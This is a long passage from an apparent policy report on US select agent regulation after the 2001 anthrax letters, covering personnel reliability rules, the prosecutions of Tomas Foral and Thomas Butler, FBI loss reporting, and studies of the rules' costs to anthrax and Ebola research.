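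None of this proves that closer observation would have prevented the letters. The best evidence of his decline at work dates from 2008, and before 2001 most colleagues saw him as a harmless eccentric who juggled at parties and played the keyboard in church. Saathoff said that Ivins had hidden his obsessions even from people very close to him. His psychiatrists knew far more, so a background investigator who called them might well have learned things his colleagues could not see.

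The panel also had the advantage of knowing whom to study. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), it did not try to produce a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of its members believed that such a profile exists.

### From the 2009 advice to the 2012 rule

The Army was the first to respond, revising its rules for work with dangerous pathogens in a regulation dated July 28, 2008, the day before Ivins died. Supervisors could now consider traits such as arrogance, inflexibility, suspiciousness and extreme mood swings as possible grounds for denying access.

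Civilian laboratories were a harder problem. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether these laboratories should also have a formal "personnel reliability program". Such programs began in nuclear and chemical weapons work and can include interviews with references, psychological and drug tests, polygraphs, credit checks and continuing supervision.

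NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against making a personnel reliability program mandatory nationwide. The board found little evidence that such measures could identify dangerous insiders, and it feared they would drive good scientists out of the field. It preferred to strengthen the FBI's check, encourage colleagues to report worrying behavior, and shorten the list of agents or divide it by risk. The board reached these conclusions without being briefed on the personnel side of the Ivins investigation, although that case was the main reason for its assignment.

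Later that year the National Research Council reached similar conclusions. It recommended keeping the FBI's check but letting people appeal based on the circumstances of an old offense, not only errors in the record. It also recommended training laboratory staff to notice and report problems, and dividing the list of select agents by risk.

President Barack Obama adopted the idea of a divided list in Executive Order 13546, signed on July 2, 2010. The order, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, required HHS and the USDA to designate as Tier 1 the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or severe economic damage. The departments had 15 months to propose security rules for these agents and 27 months to finalize them. The order also set up an advisory panel, chaired jointly by HHS and the USDA, with members from 15 departments and offices, including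 the Justice Department. The panel had four months to recommend which agents belonged in Tier 1 and how laboratories should ensure that their staff were reliable.

The panel chose 13 agents, and the final rules came out in October 2012. The rules went further than NSABB had wanted by making staff assessment compulsory, but only for Tier 1. They largely let employers choose the methods.

### What employers must do

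Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, a review by a CDC scientist, lists the added duties and notes that the anthrax case played an important part in their design. Several of them correspond to something that went wrong with Ivins:

| Duty of a laboratory with Tier 1 agents | What happened with Ivins |
|---|---|
| Assess each person's suitability before giving access | Investigators never contacted the psychiatrist he had named |
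| Continue to assess suitability afterward | Colleagues saw him deteriorate and did not report it |
| Brief staff every year on how to identify and report suspicious behavior | The behavioral panel found colleagues complacent |
| Allow access outside normal hours only to people with specific approval | He spent 31 hours in the laboratory on nights and weekends in September 2001 |

The Code of Federal Regulations requires employers, as part of the continuing assessment, to give employees a way to report their own and their colleagues' problems and to train them to use it. Employers must also enroll people with Tier 1 access in an occupational health program. But the regulations do not prescribe a psychological test, a polygraph or a passing score. A university could interview references, check an applicant's employment history, and ask supervisors to watch for changes in behavior.

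The FBI gives the employer little help, because BRAG reports to the CDC or APHIS and not to the laboratory. The statute does not entitle the employer to see what the FBI found, so a university learns that an applicant passed but not whether the search turned up, say, an arrest that was not disqualifying. By contrast, a Tier 1 laboratory must have procedures for alerting law enforcement to suspicious activity that may be criminal.

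The 2012 rule therefore gave the employer a legal duty to judge the person. The FBI still looks for legal bars, and the health or agriculture agency still decides on access, but the employer can keep someone out even if both agencies have approved them. Inspectors from the CDC and APHIS can check whether the employer has a procedure and follows it, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the employer judged someone well.

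### The arguments over personnel reliability

Critics of these programs argue above all that nobody can predict which scientist will turn to violence. The National Research Council illustrated the problem with a hypothetical polygraph test of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. A threshold that cut the false alarms to about 40 would let eight of the ten spies pass. A test with the first false-alarm rate would flag about 1,400 of the 8,902 people who had access to select agents at the end of 2024, even if none of them were dangerous.

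Psychological tests have the same problem. They can detect major mental illness, but research has found no more mental illness among terrorists than in the general population. NSABB also rejected mandatory credit checks, because the finances of graduate students and professors differ so much that a large debt reveals little about either.

Supporters of monitoring reply that they do not need to predict anything when hiring. Studies of past attacks suggest that few people act on a sudden impulse and that most give some warning, which trained colleagues may notice. This supports watching staff more than testing applicants. But the studies look back at people who carried out attacks, and many other people drink too much, quarrel with colleagues or become depressed without ever hurting anyone. Monitoring will therefore also produce false alarms, although an employer can respond to one with a conversation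 or a temporary break from the laboratory instead of a permanent ban.

If scientists think that seeing a psychiatrist could end their careers, some will avoid treatment and others will conceal it, as Ivins did on his medical forms. The behavioral panel's recommendations could make this worse. One of the 14 would require people seeking a clearance to consent to the release of their medical records, according to The Washington Times (2011). Ivins had already signed such waivers, but the investigators lacked the diligence to use them.

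Separating help from punishment is one way to reduce the stigma. The National Research Council described how the airline pilots' union does this with trained volunteers, who handle reports from a pilot's peers about stress or conflict. The volunteers keep no written records, do not answer to management, and can refer the pilot to an outside professional. NSABB similarly expected most reports about laboratory staff to involve temporary troubles, such as a divorce or a death in the family. But complete confidentiality would be hard to reconcile with Tier 1 rules, since the Responsible Official needs to know when someone should not have access.

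The remaining objection is the burden. NSABB warned that most universities lacked the staff to run psychological screening or handle the resulting legal problems. It also thought that heavy controls could isolate select agent researchers from other scientists, which might make an insider attack more likely. Limiting the rules to Tier 1 agents answers part of this objection, since about half of registered laboratories hold none and do not have to assess anyone's suitability.

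Critics can also argue that the threat is too small to justify the effort. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, and Morse notes that none involved a theft. But an insider can take a trace of a living culture and grow more, leaving nothing obviously missing. Larger amounts can also escape notice. Investigators who went through Ivins's log for RMR-1029 found that about 220 milliliters, out of roughly a liter, had gone unaccounted for before the attacks.

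## The prosecutions of Thomas Butler and Tomas Foral

A laboratory that finds a gap like the one in Ivins's log must now report it, and the report can lead to an FBI criminal investigation. Two early cases shaped what scientists expect from these investigations. In 2002 prosecutors charged Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, with keeping two old anthrax samples. In 2003 they charged Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, after he reported that vials were missing. Both investigations began before BRAG opened, so neither man had been through its checks.

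### Foral and the broken freezer

Federal law already set a maximum sentence of life in prison for possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon. The USA PATRIOT Act added an offense that requires no plan to hurt anyone. Keith's *The War on Terrorism Affects the Academy* explains that it covers anyone who knowingly possesses a type or quantity of agent not reasonably justified by research or another peaceful purpose. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, or a $500,000 fine for an institution. Material in its natural environment is exempt until someone collects it. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 added more fines and prison terms.

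Foral was the first person to face the new charge. He was studying West Nile virus when a laboratory freezer failed in October 2001, at the height of the anthrax letter attacks, and he helped move its contents. These included tissue from a cow that had died of anthrax more than 30 years earlier. He put two vials of it in a working freezer and, he said, forgot about them. University officials told the Los Angeles Times that the department chair had ordered the samples destroyed (*In the Lab, Suspicion Spreads*). Foral said nobody had passed the order on to him. In Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, he recalled being asked to "clear out" the freezer, which he took to mean that he should save what he could use.

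Someone who saw the vials tipped off the FBI, and agents found them on November 27, a month after the offense became law. The university closed the building to test it for spores. According to CBS News' *Anthrax In Campus Lab*, the FBI said the tissue would have needed further processing to become infectious.

Semiconductor Digest reported in *Student who kept anthrax in refrigerator charged* that the U.S. Attorney filed the charge in July 2002 but deferred the prosecution on condition that Foral complete a supervised program. The deal included community service, visits to a probation officer and a letter about his "illegal activities" in his military training file. His name was also added to a border watch list, and officials detained him when he returned from National Guard training abroad.

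The U.S. Attorney's office said it charged Foral because he had no authorization to save the tissue, had never worked on anthrax and had no plans to. That reasoning fits the wording of the statute. His dean replied that universities teach graduate students to keep specimens. Because Foral took the deal, no court decided whether a reference collection counts as "bona fide research".

The health agencies had no part in the decision to charge Foral. In 2001 the CDC's rules still covered only transfers, so the university did not have to register the tissue. Prosecutors could have warned Foral instead of charging him, and he said he never understood why nobody simply told him to get rid of the vials.

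### Butler's missing vials

Butler had been chief of infectious diseases at Texas Tech's Health Sciences Center since 1987 and had studied plague since the Vietnam War. He and colleagues in Tanzania were testing whether two widely available antibiotics could treat the disease. In April 2002 he returned from a visit there with cultures of the plague bacterium.

A separate dispute over money was developing. In July 2002 the university learned that the drug company Pharmacia was paying Butler directly for half the cost of his clinical studies. On January 9, 2003, the university wrote to him that compliance officials would investigate and asked for a response by January 21. This chronology comes from the Fifth Circuit's decision in his appeal, *United States v. Butler* (2005).

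On January 13 Butler reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. The university called the FBI, and about 60 agents came to the campus, according to *Destroying the Life and Career of a Valued Physician-Scientist* (Murray, Anderson and colleagues, 2005), a defense of Butler by fellow physicians and scientists. Butler answered questions for hours without a lawyer and signed a statement.

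Accounts of what Butler admitted differ. The Fifth Circuit wrote that he eventually revealed he had accidentally destroyed the vials. Murray and colleagues wrote that he conceded only that he might have sterilized them, and that he signed after assurances that the questioning would prevent any legal action. The FBI accused him of lying about the loss. He spent six nights in jail, posted $100,000 bail, and then spent months under house arrest.

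Prosecutors offered him six months in jail if he pleaded guilty to lying, and he refused. In April 2003 a grand jury indicted him on 15 counts, which covered his transport of plague samples, his statements to the FBI and his taxes. None accused him simply of losing the vials. Later that year a second indictment added 54 counts about his research contracts. The jury reached its verdict on December 1, after a three-week trial:

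| Subject of the charges | Counts | Guilty | Not guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and export of plague bacteria | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| False statements to the FBI | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Taxes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Research contracts (fraud, theft, embezzlement) | 54 | 44 | 10 |
| **Total** | **69** | **47** | **22** |

Butler's three plague convictions all concerned one parcel of cultures that he sent back to Tanzania by FedEx in September 2002. He had no export license, described the cultures on the waybill as "laboratory materials", and broke the rules for shipping hazardous goods. The jury acquitted him of smuggling samples into the United States and of lying to the FBI, so the trial did not establish what had happened to the 30 vials.

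The contract charges concerned Butler's outside agreements, not laboratory records. For each patient in a study, Pharmacia paid the university $2,400 and paid Butler another $2,400 under a second agreement, apparently without the university's knowledge. He had similar agreements with Chiron, and prosecutors said he had also hidden contracts with the Food and Drug Administration for plague research. Butler said the drug company agreements were for consulting, which the university allowed its doctors to do privately, and a former dean said he had known about this income and encouraged it. But the university had reminded Butler six times not to sign contracts himself for work done there, and the companies' representatives described the agreements as clinical studies. The jury convicted him of stealing $332,175, according to Miller in *Butler's Last Stand*.

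### The sentence and the appeal

The federal sentencing guidelines called for 78 to 97 months in prison. Judge Sam Cummings imposed 24 months, a $15,000 fine and $38,675 in restitution to the university. He explained the reduction at length at the sentencing hearing (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Excerpt from Sentencing Hearing*, 2004).

The sentencing range was so high because of the parcel to Tanzania, and most of the reduction applied to that offense. Judge Cummings noted that Butler had made only one small shipment, that it had arrived safely, and that he had sent it for research and without payment. A Commerce Department official had testified that Butler would in all likelihood have received permission if he had asked. Cummings made a further reduction because Butler's research had helped to save millions of lives and had brought the university money and prestige.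 However, he raised the offense level for the export for obstruction of justice, even though Butler had been acquitted of lying to the FBI. In the final calculation, the fraud counted for slightly more than the plague shipment.

On appeal, Butler argued that the jury should not have heard the plague and contract charges together. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in October 2005 and took the mixed verdict as a sign that the jurors had considered each charge separately. It also found enough evidence that he knowingly broke the export rules. He had shipped dangerous goods correctly more than 30 times in the 1990s, and he had a CDC document in his office explaining that exporting plague bacteria required a permit.

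The Supreme Court declined to hear Butler's case in May 2006, according to FAS's *In Support of Thomas C. Butler*. His prison term was probably over by then, since Miller's *Thomas Butler loses appeal* had reported that his release was due in January. He had lost his tenured job and his medical license.

### Deterrence or equal treatment

Butler's most prominent supporters avoided claiming that he was innocent. Alberts and Fineberg (2003), the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine, told Attorney General John Ashcroft that they could not judge his guilt but feared the case would discourage other scientists from bioterrorism research. In *The Case of Thomas Butler, Lubbock, Texas*, four Nobel laureates complained more sharply that the government was ruining a man who had reported the missing material voluntarily and cooperated with investigators (Agre,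 Altman and colleagues, 2003).

Ronald Atlas, president of the American Society for Microbiology, objected to criminal enforcement in general. He told Popular Science that scientists were used to rules that gave them "30 days to correct a situation, not years in jail". John Collier, a leading anthrax researcher at Harvard, destroyed his only strain.

Prosecutors expected more of Butler because of his eminence. They argued that the chief of infectious diseases at a medical school must have known that plague was a dangerous good. They also presented evidence that the government and drug companies had advised him on handling such material. The Washington Times (2003) reported on a letter indicating that he had told a doctor in India how to bring samples into the United States undetected. On this view, a distinguished record could not excuse a missing permit, because otherwise the permit rules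 would bind only junior scientists.

Some people in the field agreed that the fears were exaggerated. Barbara Johnson, president of the American Biological Safety Association, pointed out that laboratories already risked fines and prison under workplace safety law. She expected new federal money to outweigh any deterrent effect.

The verdict supports part of each argument. A jury found that Butler had taken more than $300,000 from his employer, so his case is poor evidence that the government imprisons scientists for bad records. The university was also investigating the contracts before he reported anything. But his report brought the FBI to his laboratory, and without it he would probably never have been tried over the parcel to Tanzania. Other researchers could see that he had gone to jail on an accusation of lying that the jury later rejected. Someone who now found a vial missing might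 reasonably call a lawyer first, or quietly correct the inventory. Either choice would hurt the health agencies, which need a quick and full account to judge whether anyone is in danger.

Foral's case is less relevant to reporting, because he had nothing to report and a third person went to the FBI. It better supports the complaint that the prosecutions were disproportionate, since prosecutors brought a charge with a ten-year maximum over two vials that a warning could have dealt with.

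### How a loss reaches the FBI today

The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Notification of theft, loss, or release*, requires a laboratory that loses a select agent to immediately notify the appropriate law enforcement agencies as well as the CDC or APHIS, even if the material has already been found.

The researcher tells the Responsible Official, who must alert the program within 24 hours and file a written form within seven days. According to *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), a study by the HHS inspector general, CDC staff then review the laboratory's security, notify the FBI if appropriate, and verify that the laboratory has contacted the police or other agencies named in its own response plan. Reports of accidental releases go to public health agencies instead.

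Congress receives a yearly account of these notifications, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021). In 2024, the program shared 14 security matters with the FBI. Laboratories reported no thefts that year, and eight of the nine losses they reported were record-keeping errors, the kind of mistake that Atlas thought a regulator should handle.

Laboratories have used an existing form to report thefts, losses and releases, and the CDC and APHIS plan a separate one for discoveries of unregistered agents, such as Foral's forgotten samples, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*.

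### Whether fear keeps laboratories quiet

The best evidence on how candidly laboratories report incidents comes from the inspector general's study. The CDC asked for it because 201 of 275 registered laboratories had reported no theft, loss or release between 2013 and 2015, and the agency suspected that some were deliberately leaving incidents unreported.

In 2017 the inspector general surveyed 21 laboratories. Ten named something that did or could discourage reporting, and eight of those ten cited fear of negative consequences. Five mentioned punishment and four mentioned damage to their reputation. Eleven of the 21 suggested making clear that reporting would not lead to punishment. One commenter urged the program to "decriminalize" the process and described the prevailing attitude as "guilty first".

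Despite the fear of reporting, HHS OIG found no evidence that the laboratories had failed to report incidents. Fourteen of the laboratories had reported at least one incident since they registered. The other seven said they had never had one, and CDC inspectors had not cited any of them for failing to report. The number of reports to the program had also risen over the years, which the CDC attributed to greater awareness of the rules.

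This is only mildly reassuring. The sample was small and not random, and inspectors can easily miss an incident that nobody wrote down. The inspector general's office can also fine laboratories for breaking the rules, so a laboratory that had hidden a loss had good reason not to admit it in the survey. And because institutions answered the survey, their answers would leave out any mistake a technician had hidden from the Responsible Official.

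The published answers also did not separate fear of the FBI from fear of the CDC, which can itself suspend a laboratory's work. The 2024 figures cannot separate the two either. Laboratories reported about 30 times as many releases, which go to health agencies, as losses, which go to the police. Fear of a criminal investigation could contribute to that gap, but so could the fact that accidents are far more common than missing vials.

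The FBI's vetting role probably adds little to whatever fear exists. It does make an indictment more damaging, because someone indicted for a serious crime becomes a restricted person, and the health agency must then revoke their access before any trial. But Congress wrote that bar into law, so any other agency that ran the background checks would have to apply it too. If BRAG moved out of the FBI, laboratories would also still have the same duty to call the police and face the same criminal penalties.

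Protecting people who promptly report their own mistakes would address the fear more directly. Removing the FBI from loss reports altogether would be riskier, because a record-keeping error can at first look the same as a theft. When Butler reported his vials missing, nobody in Lubbock could rule out theft.

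## What happened to anthrax and Ebola research after 2002

When the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Act took effect, many scientists predicted that paperwork, background checks and fear of prosecution would drive people away from research on dangerous pathogens. M. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues in a Carnegie Mellon University group later tested that prediction by comparing research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. They reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010 that both fields had grown, but that a paper now took roughly two to five times as much public money as before.

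### How the study worked

Dias and colleagues counted the papers published each year, the researchers who wrote them, and how many of those researchers were new to the field. To measure collaboration, they recorded which organizations published together. Morse explains that Dias and colleagues left out papers the rules could not have affected, such as review articles. Their funding data came from a National Institutes of Health (NIH) database of grants and RaDiUS, a RAND Corporation database of federal research spending.

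The same analysis of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent, served as a control. A general rise in the cost of microbiology should have affected *Klebsiella* research too. A change that appeared only in anthrax and Ebola research would need a more specific explanation, such as the new rules or the surge of biodefense money after the anthrax letters. The control cannot separate the effects of those two.

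### More papers, more people and more turnover

The number of papers rose markedly after the laws took effect. New scientists moved into work with the live pathogens, which did not happen in the control field, *Klebsiella* research. Many soon left, and turnover rose among select agent authors but not in the control field. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. Any field that expands quickly on new grants will take on many students, so the turnover is weak evidence that the rules drove people out.

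Several predicted harms did not appear. The university's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (CMU Portugal, 2010), reported no mass exodus of American scientists and no decline in collaboration inside the United States. The work did not become concentrated in a few "gatekeeper" institutions that others had to go through. More organizations took part than before, and the Army collaborated much more.

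After 2002, American scientists published more with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but less on anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. The rules affect that kind of work least, so they are not an obvious explanation for the decline. Press coverage obscured the difference between the two pathogens, with Grant reporting in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that American laboratories were collaborating less with foreign ones on both.

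The group also interviewed researchers by telephone. Most said collaboration had increased and their partnerships had survived the rules. But they found working together slower and more tedious because of the restrictions on sending organisms and letting visitors into the laboratory. Nearly all complained about paperwork. According to Morse, the group did not ask how much of the delay came from export licenses, which are separate from the select agent rules.

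### The cost of a paper

The most striking result was the fall in papers per million dollars of funding. The first two columns of figures below are the study's averages, as Morse gives them. The rest is an illustration calculated from those averages.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
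| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper rose by about half, even though *Klebsiella* was not subject to select agent rules. Dividing the anthrax and Ebola increases by this one gives a rough measure of the change specific to select agents. Relative to the *Klebsiella* control, an anthrax paper became about 3.7 times as expensive and an Ebola paper about 1.5 times.

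Some readers missed this adjustment. Discover's *Study*, a news item on the research, repeated a report that the control's figures had "stayed the same", which makes the whole increase look specific to anthrax and Ebola.

The ratios are also less precise than they look. The figure of three anthrax papers per million dollars is rounded, so the true average could be from 2.5 to 3.5. Because of this rounding alone, the increase for anthrax could be between 4.9 and 6.8 times.

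### How much of the increase the rules can explain

Casman blamed the two laws. She told Grant that the paperwork had doubled the time some researchers needed to finish their work, and that laboratories were spending research money on guards, cameras and walls. Morse, who had helped design the original 1996 controls, replied that the rules alone could not have caused the increase.

The main difficulty in attributing the fall in papers per dollar to the rules is the size of the funding surge. Suppose a field's annual budget rises from $1 million to $10 million and its output from 17 papers to 30. Its papers per million dollars fall from 17 to three, the same fall as in anthrax research, although no rule has changed. These numbers are invented, but total output did rise along with funding in the real case.

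Much of the new money also paid for things other than papers. *Competing Responsibilities*, a report by the scientific society AAAS and the university associations AAU and APLU, notes that increased biodefense funding after 2001 led to more spending on building high-containment laboratories. The government also wanted to create a domestic biodefense industry, according to *The American biodefense industry*, an analysis of grants and contracts from 1995 to 2005 that used the same RAND database. A company may develop a valuable vaccine under contract without publishing much about it.

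The research itself also changed. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of experiments the money paid for, or the rising price of laboratory animals and of animal studies in high containment. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) describes such studies at biosafety level 4, where scientists handle Ebola. To license a drug or vaccine against these diseases, the Food and Drug Administration requires tests in animals whose illness closely resembles the human one. These tests must follow strict quality standards that require more staff and far more documentation than ordinary experiments, and they often compete with basic research for the same rooms.

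Safety precautions at this level slow the work. Researchers wear sealed, air-fed suits that limit their movement. Before they may work alone, they practice in the suit, enter and leave the laboratory many times with a mentor, and complete many hours of supervised work. Some institutions first require experience in a less dangerous laboratory. The select agent rules did not create these precautions, and a laboratory would need them to protect its staff even without those rules.

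Morse's other explanation is weaker. He notes that universities increasingly expect scientists to pay their own salaries out of grants, which leaves less money for experiments. But researchers studying *Klebsiella*, the control, presumably faced the same pressure, so the comparison should already remove much of its effect.

By a rough calculation, if an anthrax paper became 3.7 times as expensive relative to the control, and compliance with the rules were the only reason, compliance would have to consume about 73 percent of every anthrax research dollar. The figure for Ebola would be about 34 percent, which is easier to believe. Researchers have described heavy burdens, but few as heavy as the anthrax figure implies. Even a laboratory whose work took twice as long would lose only half its output.

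Anthrax and Ebola researchers came under the same laws at the same time, yet the relative increase was much larger for anthrax, which also counts against a simple explanation. The rules may have added less to Ebola work because level 4 laboratories were already heavily guarded. Anthrax also probably drew more of the new money, since someone had just used it to kill people. The rules probably made the research slower and more expensive, but the fivefold increase is a poor estimate of their cost.

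### What researchers reported

In 2004 and 2005, Sandia National Laboratories surveyed select agent researchers about the new rules. According to Morse, over 20 percent said the rules affected their ability to collaborate at home or abroad, and about 40 percent said they had used research money for required security upgrades. Most did not report a problem with collaboration, which fits the publication data. The survey can't measure the rules' total effect on research, and some answers may reflect start-up difficulties, since the FBI cleared its first backlog of checks only in mid-2004.

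A 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, found similar complaints about the cost of security, bureaucracy, the tedium of counting samples, and barriers to foreign collaboration. But in a survey published in 2009, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. They rated the FBI's security risk assessment as the most effective part of the rules. Many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

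A count of papers would miss some of the losses. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that many curators destroyed their collections of microbes instead of registering them. Morse answers that the program tried hard to place unwanted collections elsewhere, and that nobody knows how many had already disappeared for lack of money. At least two prominent scientists also announced that they would give up select agent work.

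The select agent rules can also keep a collection from forming. John Galgiani, who directed a University of Arizona center on Valley Fever, a fungal lung disease, relied on other laboratories to send him strains from patients. The Scientist's *Select agent security clearance stymies research* reported that, nearly two years after the law passed, those laboratories were destroying the samples instead. Destroying a select agent is less work for a diagnostic laboratory than transferring it, so the rules encourage busy laboratories to throw away material that researchers could use.

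Later evidence comes from consultations rather than measurements. In 2015 a White House committee collected comments from 118 people and organizations, mostly through two meetings and written submissions. The National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2015) described the mood as a "love-hate" relationship. Commenters said that inspections made laboratory staff more careful and that the rules had helped prevent unauthorized releases. They also said that the burden was driving students and established scientists toward other organisms, but the committee noted that they provided no data on this. People with complaints are more likely to attend such a meeting, so the comments are evidence of what kinds of problems existed but not of how common they were.

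The fullest later account is *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), by Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, who interviewed scientists, safety officers, public health laboratories and companies for a project sponsored by the Air Force Academy. They too warned that they had not consulted enough people to say how widespread any adverse effects were. They found little or no quantitative data on the indirect effects of the rules, such as lost expertise, and criticized most earlier studies for failing to separate those effects from the effects of changes in research funding.

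Their interviews nevertheless include two comparisons that avoid some of the weaknesses of the 2010 study. In 2012 HHS added the SARS coronavirus to the select agent list. Many researchers then closed their SARS programs and moved to viruses that were not on the list. One of them knew the rules from earlier work with a select agent and left mainly to avoid the administrative work. This case compares research on the same virus before and after regulation, without a sudden increase in funding that could also have affected the results, although interest in SARS may already have been fading.

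Several universities had recruited few or no select agent researchers in recent years but had kept recruiting people who studied tuberculosis and other dangerous organisms that are not select agents. High containment alone therefore cannot explain the drop. Funding could explain part of it, since universities hire where they expect grants.

There are similar complaints outside the United States. *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* (Goossens, 2024), a personal history by a researcher in Paris, describes how successive layers of regulation affected anthrax research there from the start of this century. Goossens hopes that the Institut Pasteur will one day resume its anthrax research.

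### Which costs come from which half of the program

The 2010 study cannot divide the costs between the health agencies and the FBI. Registration, security rules and background checks all took effect within about a year of one another, so a comparison of the years before and after 2002 captures them together. The interviews allow a rough division. In the table below, the figure for security clearances comes from Shurtleff and colleagues and the rest from Berger and colleagues:

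| Source of the cost | Who requires it | What laboratories reported |
|---|---|---|
| Locks, barriers and alarms | CDC and APHIS | Maintenance costs about as much as buying and installing the equipment |
| Proof that killed samples are dead | CDC and APHIS, since 2017 | About $100,000 for two lower-risk agents, up to several million dollars for many procedures |
| Plans, inventories and other records | CDC and APHIS | As much as 20 to 25 percent of one researcher's time |
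| Suitability assessment for Tier 1 agents | CDC and APHIS, but the employer does it | Over $2,000 a person, including background checks |
| Security risk assessment | Congress, and the FBI does it | A wait of one to a few months for citizens, and sometimes much longer for foreigners |
| Background investigation for a clearance | Some employers, especially government laboratories | A wait of 3 to 24 months |

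#### Security and testing

Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported the government's estimate that the first rule would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each of them between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. The program never became nearly that large, and at the end of 2015 it had 291 registered institutions. Either the estimate was too high or many institutions got rid of their agents, and the available figures do not show which.

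The 2012 rules raised the cost again for Tier 1 agents by requiring three physical barriers instead of two, an alarm system, and guards or police who could respond within 15 minutes. Laboratories that already met Defense Department standards had little to add. The changes were hardest on public health and veterinary laboratories, which often occupy old buildings (the average veterinary diagnostic laboratory was about 40 years old) and pay for most of their own infrastructure.

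Companies often avoid these costs by hiring a contract laboratory to do their select agent work. The contractor includes the cost of security in its fees, which the government usually pays because it funds most development of drugs and vaccines against these agents. The government then gets less research for the same money, which is one way the rules could have contributed to the fall in papers per dollar.

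The testing requirement took money from research more directly. The CDC and APHIS added it after the discovery in 2015 that Defense Department laboratories had sent out anthrax samples containing live spores. Laboratories had to show that their own methods of killing an agent worked, and because this involved experiments, they paid for it from research grants instead of general overhead. Testing was especially difficult for viruses. To check that a virus is dead, a scientist adds the treated sample to living cells and sees whether they become infected. The chemicals that kill the virus also poison the cells, so the scientist has to dilute the sample first, which makes a small amount of surviving virus harder to detect. Nearly a year after the rule took effect, several virus laboratories still had no approved method.

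#### Inspections and inventories

The White House committee heard that inspectors from different agencies, or from the same agency in different years, interpreted the rules differently. A laboratory might rewrite its procedures to satisfy one inspector and then have to change them for the next. Slow approval of new experiments caused some scientists to miss grant deadlines. Several institutions employed at least one person full time to handle compliance.

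Researchers complained most about inventories. Casman said in 2010 that scientists had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same room. By 2015 at the latest, the regulations required laboratories to account for each vial or plate, but to measure quantities only of toxins, not of living agents. The committee still told the program to make sure inspectors did not ask for more, since thawing a frozen sample to measure it can ruin it. Some of the burden may therefore have come from inspectors and cautious institutions that went beyond the written rule.

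The committee also agreed with scientists that even a perfect inventory cannot rule out the theft of a trace of living culture. Vial-by-vial records therefore provide limited security against an insider, and they take a lot of time to keep. The committee still wanted laboratories to keep inventories as a matter of good management.

The program has since adopted some of the committee's recommendations, including an electronic paperwork system and a scale that separates trivial findings from serious ones. The 2015 complaints may therefore overstate the burden today.

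#### Waiting for the FBI

The FBI once put the average cost of its check at about $181, less than a tenth of what some employers spend on a suitability assessment. The larger cost is paying new staff who cannot yet do the job. If a laboratory pays a new technician $5,000 a month and she waits two months for approval, it spends $10,000 before she can handle the pathogen alone. Not all of that is wasted, because new staff often train in an ordinary laboratory while they wait.

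Delay can also cost a laboratory part of its grant. Researchers told Berger and colleagues that they could carry over at most a quarter of a year's grant money into the next year, so a late hire might make them miss the goals they had promised.

These reports of long waits can be true even if the FBI finishes more than 95 percent of checks within 45 days, as it claims. The FBI starts counting when it has a complete application, while the laboratory starts counting when it hires someone. The time in between includes fingerprinting, correcting forms and, for a foreigner, getting a visa and moving to the United States.

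Many accounts of slow vetting also combine the FBI's check with other requirements. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that she needed about a month to get into her institute's level 4 laboratory in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months to enter even the level 3 laboratory where training began. That period included psychological and medical tests as well as background checks, and the Army adds its own rules to the program's. Shurtleff and colleagues put health screening alone at one to two months. A top secret clearance can take far longer than the FBI's check, but neither the statute nor the program requires one.

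The White House committee identified one delay caused directly by the FBI, which repeated its check when a scientist changed laboratories. The committee recommended ending this wait, and the program no longer requires a new check for someone with a current approval.

#### Foreign researchers and visitors

Vetting most clearly burdens foreign researchers, whose checks can take much longer because the FBI has more trouble getting information about them. Some laboratories told Berger and colleagues that they had stopped hiring foreigners because they could not afford to pay them while they waited. One large university veterinary laboratory, which often employed the spouses of foreign students as technicians, decided not to register partly because it expected long checks.

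The law bars only some foreigners, so a laboratory that stops hiring foreigners altogether turns away many people the FBI would have cleared. These people never apply for clearance, so the FBI's refusal rate of about half a percent does not include them, and nobody has published a count of them.

Visiting scientists face a similar problem, though the FBI is only partly responsible for it. To limit their liability, most host institutions make visitors join the host's select agent program, even if they already belong to one at home. Several research institutions have cut back or ended visits for this reason, which deprives their scientists of the chance to learn new techniques from guests and students of a way to train.

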